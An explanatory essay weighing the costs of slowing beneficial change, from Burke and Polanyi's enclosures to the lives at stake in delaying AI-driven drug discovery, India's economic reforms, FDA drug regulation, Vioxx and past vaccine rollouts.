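# The costs of slowing beneficial change, from lives lost to cosmic resources

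## What does gradual change promise, and what is it said to cost?

Gradualism is the view that large changes to human life should come slowly enough for people to live with each stage and change course before the next. The politician Edmund Burke urged it against the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). In 2026 Pope Leo XIV asked for a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economics paper on regulating risky technologies, quotes that line with some sympathy.

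The main objection to gradualism is that while some people deliberate over a change that would cure diseases or end poverty, others go without its benefits, and some of them die before it arrives. The cost of delay is the good that is lost, rather than merely postponed, because a beneficial change arrives later. If a town's new bridge opens a year late but also stands a year longer, the town has mostly postponed its crossings. But a patient who dies the month before a drug arrives loses all the benefit it could have given them.

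### The case for going slowly

The argument for gradualism starts from how badly people judge conditions far from their own. People today lack the experience to say whether they would want a radically different life, such as one in a body that never ages, and the experience might also change what they want. Asking the people who would end up living that way does not settle the matter. They might be content because things went well, or because some process altered them until they liked what they had, and it is hard to tell from the present which it would be.

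People are much better at judging a condition one step away than a distant one. They can form a fair idea of what the next few years would be like, and of whom they would trust to decide what comes after. Gradualists therefore want to replace one long-range judgement with a series of short-range ones, each made by people who have lived near what they are judging and have the concepts for it. But a series of steps that each look fine can end somewhere nobody at the start would have agreed to go. Slow change gives people time to notice this drift but doesn't ensure that they do.

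Burke argued that gradual reform also makes mistakes easier to catch. He agreed with critics that it might take many years, and said that it should. An untried scheme has no record of faults for critics to point to, whereas in slow reform "the effect of each step is watched" and the result guides the next one. He wrote that he had never seen a plan that did not gain from the remarks of people less able than its author, and such remarks take time to arrive. He also thought that caution, which is sensible when building with brick and timber, becomes a duty when a sudden change can make many people miserable.

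Burke's method works only if faults appear before the next step and people can still undo or repair the previous one. Asbestos can take decades to cause disease, so a society that reviewed its building materials every five years could have approved it several times before the disease appeared.

The remaining part of the case for gradual change concerns institutions and customs. The sociologist William Ogburn wrote in 1922 that technology tends to move ahead of the institutions around it, leaving society badly fitted to its own tools for a while. He called this "cultural lag". *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) applies the idea to current AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with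 more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get more out of a model by using more computing power when it answers, so these thresholds may now miss models they were meant to cover.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the comparison in symbols. Let τ_AI be the typical interval between important new AI capabilities reaching users, and τ_response the time people need to assess such a change and respond adequately. A mismatch exists when

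τ_AI < τ_response.

This implies less than one might expect, as the paper itself stresses, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the change may be small and the safety margin wide. Gradualists who object to speed itself therefore make a weaker argument than they could, since the speed of change matters relative to the speed of adjustment.

### The English enclosures

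In *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi (1944) based his account of the Tudor enclosures on that comparison. Landlords hedged off open fields and commons that villagers had long used, and turned much of the ploughland into sheep pasture. Judged purely as an improvement, enclosure worked. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and where the owner kept ploughing, employment held up and the food supply grew.

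Pasture was harsher because it destroyed houses and jobs, though the wool also supplied a spreading cottage industry in which some of the evicted could earn a living. An official document of 1607 described the interests at stake as the poor man's "Habitation" and the gentleman's "Improvement".

Polanyi thought that whether the change ruined or enriched people depended on whether new livelihoods appeared as fast as the old ones vanished. Suppose, for illustration, that enclosure will displace 1,000 households in a district, and the local cloth trade can employ 50 more households each year. If landlords displace 50 a year, the change takes twenty years and every household finds work. If they displace all 1,000 within two years, 900 households have no livelihood at the end of the second year, and the last of them must wait another eighteen years. But at the slower pace, the last fields yield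 their improvement eighteen years later than they could have.

From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown tried to restrain enclosure by law and royal prerogative, and to relieve its victims. Nineteenth-century historians thought this futile because the enclosers won in the end. Polanyi replied that they had judged the policy by the wrong aim: "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". A policy that cannot stop a trend may still slow it, and he held that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure. By the time of the Industrial Revolution, some 150 years later, educated people had abandoned the idea of slowing change, and the dislocation Polanyi describes was far worse.

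Polanyi's claim that the Crown saved England is a conjecture, although the reasoning about the two rates does not depend on it. He concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and they could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. His argument gives no estimate of how fast enclosure went, or how fast it would have gone if the Crown had not intervened.

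The same history also supports the case against slowing change. By the seventeenth century, landlords were enclosing land much more often for ploughing, which raised the food supply. The Crown kept resisting enclosure, partly because the issue helped it in its struggle with the gentry. To whatever extent it succeeded, it was by then delaying growth in the food supply.

### Pacing, pausing and giving up

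Polanyi credits the Crown with pacing, which means slowing a development without stopping it. A pause stops a development for a time, with the intention of resuming, and permanent renunciation gives it up for good. People often confuse the three when they argue about delay, including in AI policy. The 2023 open letter quoted in *Technology Speed Limits* asked for a pause in "giant AI experiments", on the ground that powerful systems should wait until people are confident that the risks are manageable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to kill everyone, propose a worldwide ban with no end date. That sounds like renunciation, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay.

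The distinction matters because these policies forfeit very different amounts. Renouncing a technology forfeits its whole benefit forever. A ten-year pause forfeits the benefit of those ten years, and ten years of slower progress loses less, since part of the benefit arrives along the way. So even if renouncing a technology would be a disaster, slowing it might not be. Critics can answer that a milder policy may become stricter, and Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause that it "calcifies" into a ban.

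### What waiting can buy

One benefit of going slowly is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A firm can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost, and nobody will buy the factory back. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

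- **Build now.** On average the factory earns $100 at once and $100 in every later year, which is worth $1,100 today. Subtract the $800 and the firm is $300 ahead.
- **Wait a year, and build only if the price rises.** After a rise the factory is worth $1,650, a gain of $850 over its cost. After a fall the firm builds nothing and loses nothing. Half of $850 is $425, and $425 a year from now is worth $386 today.

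Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of sales. A manager who asked only whether the factory would be profitable would have mistakenly built it at once.

If the factory cost $500, building now would be the better choice, worth $600 against $523 for waiting, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. Pindyck puts the break-even cost at $642. The example therefore supports delaying projects that are a close call, but not those that are plainly good.

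Environmental economists reached a related idea in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when it is worth postponing something like clearing a forest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for their argument: uncertainty, a step that cannot be reversed, and a chance of learning something by waiting, without which delay has no benefit.

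*Technology Speed Limits* applies the same reasoning to dangerous technologies, where restraint now preserves the option to stop later if the evidence turns out to be bad. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, postponing action avoids spending money that can't be recovered on controls that may prove unnecessary, but it also lets warming continue. The objection to gradualism is similar, in that a society that waits to learn more about a cure keeps its options open, but people die in the meantime.

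### Four kinds of loss

Critics of delay point to four losses, which fall on different people and over very different stretches of time.

| What delay loses | Who loses it | Over what span |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the change would have saved | People alive now, the old and the sick first | Days to decades |
| Relief from poverty | Today's poor and their children | Years to a few generations |
| Use of the resources of space | Mostly people who will never exist | Up to billions of years |
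| Urgent goods that cannot come in stages | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have followed | As long as the danger lasts |

Deaths are the easiest harm of delay to picture. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, from all causes. Delaying a particular change causes only the share of those deaths that the change would have prevented. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, for whom each day of waiting adds a small danger that accumulates over time.

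Poverty mostly reduces the quality of a person's life, but also shortens it somewhat. Health economists combine quality and length in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is. Someone who spends twenty years at a weight of 0.6 when they could have had 0.9 has lost six QALYs, and prosperity in old age does not restore them. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a gamble on rapid change, and so more reason to want it early.

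Whether the unused resources of space count as a cost of delay depends on a dispute in ethics. On the person-affecting view, the only people whose welfare matters are those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, good lives count equally whether or not the people who would live them exist yet. If a delay means that a settlement of a million happy people never exists, that is a great loss on the impersonal view but no loss on the person-affecting view, because nobody suffers it.

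In *Astronomical Waste*, the paper that made the cosmic loss a standard topic, Bostrom (2003) argues that on the person-affecting view, nearly all the loss from delay falls on people already alive. Almost any large decision, including whether to hurry or go slowly, changes who conceives a child and when, so hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist "whatever we choose".

Gradualism faces a different problem with urgent goods that cannot come in stages, because the gradual method itself fails. A half-built sea wall, for example, does not keep out a flood. The case critics press hardest is ending a period of high existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, but it would if it ended all prospect of recovery.

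How these losses compare also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent, the middle rate in Bostrom's 2026 models, a year of healthy life 24 years from now counts for about half as much as one today, and one a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting for moral goods. Applying the 3 percent rate indefinitely reduces even vast benefits ten thousand years away to practically nothing, while this year's deaths keep almost their full weight.

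## How many lives and how much poverty does a delay cost?

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day agrees well with population statistics. In their regularly updated page *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) put the world total for 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. A year's delay would account for all 63 million deaths only if the change would have prevented every death in the world from its first day.

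Even the superintelligence in Bostrom's model would not prevent every death. He assumes that its medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, roughly 0.07 percent a year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would still leave about 5.7 million deaths a year.

A count of deaths also doesn't show how much life each person loses. Someone saved from one illness will later die of something else, so treatment gives them extra years. An infant who survives malaria may gain 70 years, and a frail 88-year-old who survives pneumonia perhaps three or four. In Bostrom's main model people gain 1,360 years on average, but he also considers a case where they gain only 20 because medicine does not affect ageing. If the same number of people die waiting, the years of life lost are 68 times greater in the main model.

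### Why a late start costs a year of the full benefit

Suppose a new therapy will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, but prevents only 100,000 in its first year because few clinics offer it. Launching it a year late would lead to a million more deaths in total, because every later stage of its rollout would also come a year late.

| Year | Deaths prevented, launch on time | Deaths prevented, launch a year late | Shortfall |
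|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 900,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 and later | 1,000,000 a year | 1,000,000 a year | 0 |

The late therapy is behind at every stage of the rollout, and the shortfalls add up to one full year at the mature level. To see why this always happens, let S(T) be the number of deaths the therapy prevents in its first T years of use. By a given date, a therapy launched on time has prevented S(T) deaths, and one launched D years late has prevented S(T − D). The difference is what the therapy prevents between year T − D and year T. If it has settled by then at B deaths a year,

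loss = S(T) − S(T − D) = D × B.

The loss is as large as one year's benefit after the rollout is complete, but the people who die are those who fall ill during the rollout. Discounting at 3 percent a year therefore reduces the loss by only about a tenth in this example.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. If all progress moved forward by a year, humanity would skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality of life, which could be much higher. A year's delay would do the reverse. But this holds only if humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out. If progress causes the end, for instance because someone eventually invents a weapon that destroys humanity, delay postpones the end too, and humanity gets an extra year at today's level without losing one later. The therapy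 example similarly assumes that starting the therapy a year late doesn't also push back the date when it stops being useful.

The loss also shrinks if the slower path catches up. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord measures the value of any such change as the area between the curves for the two courses of events, which is small if the curves soon meet. Suppose health services spend the year of waiting training staff, so that the late therapy prevents 300,000 deaths in year 2 and follows the original course from then on. The only lives lost to the delay are then the 100,000 that the therapy would have saved in year 1, and this is the only case in which the first-year figure is the right measure of the loss.

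Putting these points together gives a rough formula:

life-years lost ≈ D × f × N × L.

The number of life-years lost to a slowdown is D × f × N × L, where D is the length of the slowdown in years, f is the fraction of it that reaches the people who would benefit, N is the number of people the mature change would help each year, and L is the number of years of life each of them would gain. If a therapy would give a million people a year ten extra years each, a one-year slowdown loses ten million life-years if f is 1, and 2.5 million if f is a quarter. Arguments about delay tend to concentrate on N, which is often the easiest of these to look up. For AI and medicine, most of the uncertainty is in f.

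### Would slower AI mean later cures?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet the same essay calls for slower AI development, perhaps to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work.

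If his medical forecast is right, a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths. OpenAI attributes 74 percent of deaths to noncommunicable diseases such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes, which is about 47 million a year. If AI's cures would eventually prevent half of these, a one-year slowdown that delayed the cures by a full year would lead to about 23 million additional deaths. If it delayed them by only three months, there would be about 6 million.

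Clinical trials limit how soon the forecast could come true, though. OpenAI puts their average length at nearly 7.5 years, and Amodei says a drug takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a cure would have to enter trials by early 2029 to reach patients within ten years of his September essay. *Transformer*, an AI news site, reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market.

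Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is among the furthest along. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in an earlier, smaller trial, patients taking 60 mg a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. In July 2026 the company announced the start of Phase 3, the late-stage testing that regulators rely on. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable.

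| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies the target protein | End of 2019 |
| Last of 320 Phase 3 patients enrols | November 2028 (planned) |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) |

That is almost eleven years from target to approval. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt and other reporters that its record for going from nothing to a drug candidate is 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Each patient takes part for only 52 weeks, but finding 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics will take more than two years. At least half of the people diagnosed with the disease in September 2026 will probably have died by the hoped-for approval date.

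A slowdown in frontier AI would do these patients almost no harm, since AI's main work on rentosertib is over. The same is true for patients waiting for other drugs already in trials. A slowdown could do more harm to people waiting for drugs that nobody has discovered yet.

Long trials offer less protection against the harm of slower drug discovery than they appear to. If a trial takes four years and can start only after discovery, a drug discovered a year late arrives a year late, just as it would if the trial took four months. The deaths caused by a slowdown come later when trials are long, but there are just as many of them.

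How much a slowdown in AI delays a discovery depends on how soon scientists would make it without AI. Suppose researchers using present methods would find a treatment in n years, and a future AI would find it in a years. If the AI arrives D years late, they will have the treatment after n years or D + a years, whichever is sooner. The slowdown therefore delays the discovery by D or n − a years, whichever is smaller. If researchers would need twenty years and AI would need one, a two-year slowdown delays the treatment by the full two years. If researchers would need only eighteen months, the same slowdown delays it by six months.

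When drugs already have to wait for trials, slowing AI drug discovery does not reduce the number tested. Suppose hospitals can test 100 candidates a year and developers already have 150 waiting. An AI that raises the number waiting to 300 gets no more drugs tested, so patients lose nothing on that account if it arrives late. Amodei expects something similar, warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI will "jam or overload" the approval system unless governments reform it.

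But AI could also improve the drugs that enter trials. Only about a tenth of them succeed, and ProMarket attributes most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug to trials and the failures within them. If AI raised the success rate to a fifth, the same 100 tests would yield twenty drugs instead of ten. A year's delay in reaching that rate would mean ten fewer drugs, even if trials never got faster.

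Amodei has also speculated that trials of better drugs might take only a year. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She uses the example of osteoporosis. Rats with their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet such a trial still takes three to five years, requires 10,000 to 16,000 people, and costs $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough fractures to happen. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

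Amodei answers that AI will find drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But when a disease progresses slowly, even a small trial takes a long time. Amodei and Teslo both want regulators to accept earlier signs of benefit, such as bone density in place of fractures. The change to bone density took twelve years of effort, and Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than on the science.

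AI may also shorten trials directly. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) tests TrialGPT 2.0, which gives doctors a ranked list of trials suited to a patient. In rentosertib's case, halving the time needed to recruit patients would bring approval forward by about a year. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also describes such matching as promising, but predicts that AI will speed up different sciences by different amounts, depending on how easily researchers can check its results. A computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, but a drug has to be tested in people.

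So f is probably close to zero for the next few years, because the drugs that could reach patients in that time are already in trials. It could be much higher in the 2030s, especially for diseases that researchers are far from curing by other means. Teslo notes that better AI models also need data from human trials, so trials may limit the pace of discovery too, which would lower f again. Nobody has measured f, which accounts for the entire difference between 6 million and 23 million deaths in the example above.

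### Illness and poverty that need no new technology

Methods people already know would also relieve much of the suffering that a delay might prolong. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, links 34.8 million deaths, more than half of the total, to risks that people can change, according to *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*. *The European Program for Prevention (EPP)* attributes 79.6 percent of the burden of heart disease and strokes to such risks, mainly high blood pressure, poor diet, high cholesterol and polluted air.

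These totals are uncertain. The study's estimate of deaths from environmental and workplace risks rose from 8.2 million in its 2013 round to 13.9 million in its 2023 round. No health service could prevent all the deaths in these totals, since people find it hard to change their diets, and a new drug may be the easiest way to lower a familiar risk.

Existing remedies reduce the harm from a delay only if people use them. Suppose a new heart drug arrives a year late and would have prevented a million deaths in that year. If doctors use the year to put more patients on cheap blood-pressure pills, and this saves 400,000 of those people, the delay leads to 600,000 deaths. If doctors carry on as before, it leads to the full million.

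Extreme poverty raises the same issue more sharply, because money alone could end most of it. About 800 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2025, according to Brookings. Governments do not know how much most poor families consume, so Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, designed a rule that sets each household's cash payment from things an official can check, such as what the house is made of. They estimated that cutting extreme poverty from 12 percent of the population to 1 percent in 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor would cost $170 billion a year.

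The same reduction would cost less than a fifth as much with perfect knowledge of who needed what, because without that knowledge some money inevitably goes to families who don't need it. But paying everyone a basic income would cost about five times more. Sahoo and colleagues estimate the cost for the whole world at roughly 0.3 percent of global output. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts this at about $318 billion a year, or some $400 for each person now in extreme poverty.

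The estimate leaves out the cost of delivering the money. In an October 2025 draft covering 19 countries, Sahoo and colleagues add that donors would have to find new money rather than divert it from existing programmes, and that transfers this large could push up prices and exchange rates. They used a poverty line of $2.15 a day, and the newer $3 line would raise the estimate by half. Even so, the lack of an invention is clearly not why extreme poverty persists.

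Extreme poverty could still last longer if growth slows. Suppose that escaping it raises a person's quality of life by 0.1 on the QALY scale. Each year's delay in ending it for 800 million people then loses 80 million QALYs, as many as two million deaths would if each took forty healthy years. It is doubtful that slower AI would cause such a delay. Brookings credits growth with most of the fall in poverty between 1960 and 2010, but finds that the remaining poor increasingly live in a few fragile states with weak growth prospects. AI may enrich the rest of the world for years before it helps them much. It would make the transfers easier for rich countries to afford, but those countries can already afford them and have not paid.

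### India's late reforms

The best-known attempt to count deaths from slow growth concerns India. For decades after independence, its governments pursued self-sufficiency and state control of industry, and income per person grew by only 1.49 percent a year. Growth picked up after tentative reforms around 1980 and again as the reforms deepened. In 2009 the journalist Swaminathan Aiyar estimated, in the Cato Institute's *Socialism Kills*, that if India had begun reforming a decade earlier, 14.5 million more children would have survived and 109 million more people would have escaped poverty.

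His method, which Econlib (2009) quotes, was to move India's growth record back by ten years. The 1970s get the growth rate of the 1980s (2.89 percent a year), the 1980s get that of the 1990s (4.19 percent), and the 1990s get that of the early 2000s (6.78 percent). After that, growth is the same in both histories. The steps in between cancel out, so India in effect swaps a decade at the old slow rate for a decade at the new fast one, in the same way that a late therapy loses a mature year. If the 1970s rate was about 1.49 percent, Indians would have been richer from 2000 onwards by a factor of

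(1.0678 ÷ 1.0149)¹⁰ ≈ 1.66.

Aiyar then estimated how higher income would have changed infant mortality, using an elasticity, the percentage by which infant mortality changes when income rises by 1 percent. In *Delayed economic reform killed 14.5 million children*, a column on his site Swaminomics, he reports that infant mortality in 2008 would have been 27 per thousand births instead of 54. The elasticity must be about −1.4 for a 66 percent rise in income to halve infant mortality.

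Other researchers find much weaker effects. Bhalotra (2008), in *Childhood Mortality and Economic Growth*, compared 15 Indian states over three decades and found an elasticity of −0.7 for deaths before age five. The elasticity fell to −0.6 after she allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends such as better medical technology. She also cites elasticities of −0.15 and −0.31 from *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers's study of developing countries. The table applies each estimate to Aiyar's faster growth and scales his total to match. This is only a rough check, partly because these studies include deaths up to age five.

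| Elasticity | Infant deaths per thousand births in 2008 | Children saved |
|---|---|---|
| About −1.4, implied by Aiyar's figures | 27 | 14.5 million |
| −0.7, Bhalotra before adjustment | 38 | About 8 million |
| −0.6, Bhalotra after adjustment | 40 | About 7 million |
| −0.31, Pritchett and Summers | 46 | About 4 million |
| −0.15, Pritchett and Summers | 50 | About 2 million |

Aiyar expected criticism of this sort. He repeated his estimate in *Fast growth will save lives not the Food Security Bill* (2013) and argued that even if the true number were 10 million, it would still be a monumental tragedy. The same is surely true of 2 million. But anyone weighing deaths from delay against other dangers needs to know which number is right, because Aiyar's estimate and the 2 million figure differ by a factor of seven.

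Every row in the table also rests on the assumption that earlier reform would have brought India the same growth sooner, which is doubtful. Slate Star Codex's *Indian Economic Reform* (2019) discusses statistical work that dates the upturn to 1980 or 1987, depending on the measure of national output. If the later date is right, some of the growth that Aiyar shifts to earlier years may owe little to reform. An Econlib reader objected that oil prices and political stability also changed between the 1970s and 1980s. India's share of working-age adults was rising too, which helps growth, and no reform could have made that happen ten years earlier.

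Growth was not the only way to save these children, either. Bhalotra found that income had a clear effect on child deaths in only 8 of the 15 states, and that growth reduced child deaths less after 1981. She also notes that during the 1990s, child mortality fell by nearly 5 percent a year in Bangladesh and by less than 3 percent in India, although Bangladesh's economy grew more slowly.

Aiyar's calculation is weaker evidence against gradual reform than it may seem, because his imaginary India starts reforming sooner than the real one but no faster. Someone who wanted step-by-step reform from 1970 could accept every number in his paper. But we can also use the same arithmetic to estimate the loss from slower reform. If India had spent a second decade growing at 4.19 percent a year before it reached 6.78 percent, its people would have ended up about 22 percent poorer.

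## What have past delays and past haste cost?

Aiyar had to imagine a different history for a whole economy. Researchers can more reliably estimate the harm from delaying a single product, such as a drug or a vaccine, because they know when it arrived, how many people used it and roughly how well it worked. Some have also measured the harm from releasing a product before anyone had checked it properly.

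### American drug law after thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, by the usual estimate. Few of them were American. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept requesting better evidence of safety from the company applying to sell it in the United States, and she never approved it.

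Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement was an odd response, because thalidomide worked as a sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the US market under the 1938 safety law.

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated what the new requirement had cost by comparing drug introductions before and after the law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page hostile to the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, a smaller share of the drugs that still reached the market should have been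 useless, but Peltzman found no such drop. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, plus $50 million in higher prices.

The main weakness of Peltzman's study is that the law was not the only thing that changed in the early 1960s. Thalidomide had frightened drug companies everywhere, and chemists may already have made the easiest discoveries. Drug discovery also slowed, though by less, in Britain, where the American law did not apply. Peltzman also judged whether drugs worked by how their sales held up as doctors and patients gained experience of them. Reason magazine, which admired the study, expected the FDA's defenders to reject the idea that buyers are good judges of whether a drug works. His total is in dollars, not lives, so it can't be compared directly with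 the number of thalidomide's victims.

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points to a cost that such studies tend to leave out. People waiting for an approved treatment often take substitutes that the FDA does not regulate and that may be useless or dangerous, so withholding a drug until it has been tested does not necessarily keep them from taking untested ones.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

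In 1992, to speed up drug review, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate what patients gained by getting drugs sooner. They estimated that the economic benefit was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

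To estimate the harm, they looked at the drugs that companies had submitted under the scheme and later withdrew for safety reasons. They blamed every withdrawal on faster review and assumed that nobody had benefited from any of these drugs. Even so, they estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years. On these figures, faster review saved at least two and a half times as many life-years as it took away.

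But this "extreme upper bound" was probably far too low because it undercounted deaths from a single drug, Vioxx. Merck sold this arthritis painkiller from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The bound included 1,349 Vioxx deaths, a figure based on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies. Most people who have a heart attack while taking a painkiller have no reason to report the painkiller.

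David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues (2005) instead compared Vioxx users in a large Californian health plan with patients taking similar painkillers. Scaling the difference up to the whole country, they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. They assumed from national data that 44 percent of these cases were fatal, which implies 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson's team used, Vioxx alone would have caused the loss of 630,000 to a million life-years. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected, "These are not real deaths," and said they were only the output of a mathematical model.

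Even if Graham's numbers are right, faster review did more harm than good only if a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. If the chance of that is p, faster review lost an expected 630,000 × p to 1,000,000 × p life-years through Vioxx and gained 140,000 to 310,000. Faster review was still worth it on all of these figures if p was below about 14 percent, and did more harm than good on all of them if p was above about 49 percent. Nobody knows p, but a longer review mostly gives officials more time with the same trials, without adding patients, so half seems high.

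*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) tested more directly whether haste does harm. If deadlines make reviewers careless, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems than other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors in the data, Carpenter published new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. That is roughly nine more problem drugs than expected at the lower rate.

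Perhaps these drugs were harder to judge. Reviewers take longer when they have doubts, so the drugs most likely to cause trouble end up near the deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected the data in a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others and allowed for more differences between drugs. The link was then no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. A warning on the label also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone died, and a drug that needs one may still save more people than it harms.

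Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before big national holidays. These drugs later caused more hospital stays and deaths. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) gives their estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The three economists found no signs that December drugs were harder to review. The result held after they allowed for the disease a drug treats and whether it had priority status.

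If they are right, this haste is especially wasteful, because a drug cleared before Christmas instead of in late January reaches patients only a few weeks sooner.

### A polio vaccine and the COVID-19 vaccines

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a huge trial on American schoolchildren. The government licensed it the same day. Salk's vaccine used virus killed with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. Paul Offit (2005), in *The Cutter Incident*, estimates that these batches gave about 40,000 children a mild case of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had tested samples of Cutter's vaccine the year before and seen monkeys become paralysed. She told her superiors, but they did not stop the licence.

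Polio itself was far worse. In 1952, the worst year of the epidemic, it paralysed about 21,000 Americans, or 58 a day. The paralysis that Cutter caused equalled less than four days of the disease at that rate, or about a week in a year half as bad. So the incident is poor evidence for delaying a good vaccine by a year, but much better evidence for a delay of a few days in April, months before polio's late-summer peak, to follow up Eddy's result.

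COVID-19 vaccines arrived during a deadly wave. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Using deaths above the normal level, they estimated that 31.4 million people would have died of COVID-19 without vaccines between December 2020 and December 2021, and that vaccination saved 19.8 million of them. Using only officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination saved 14.4 million people.

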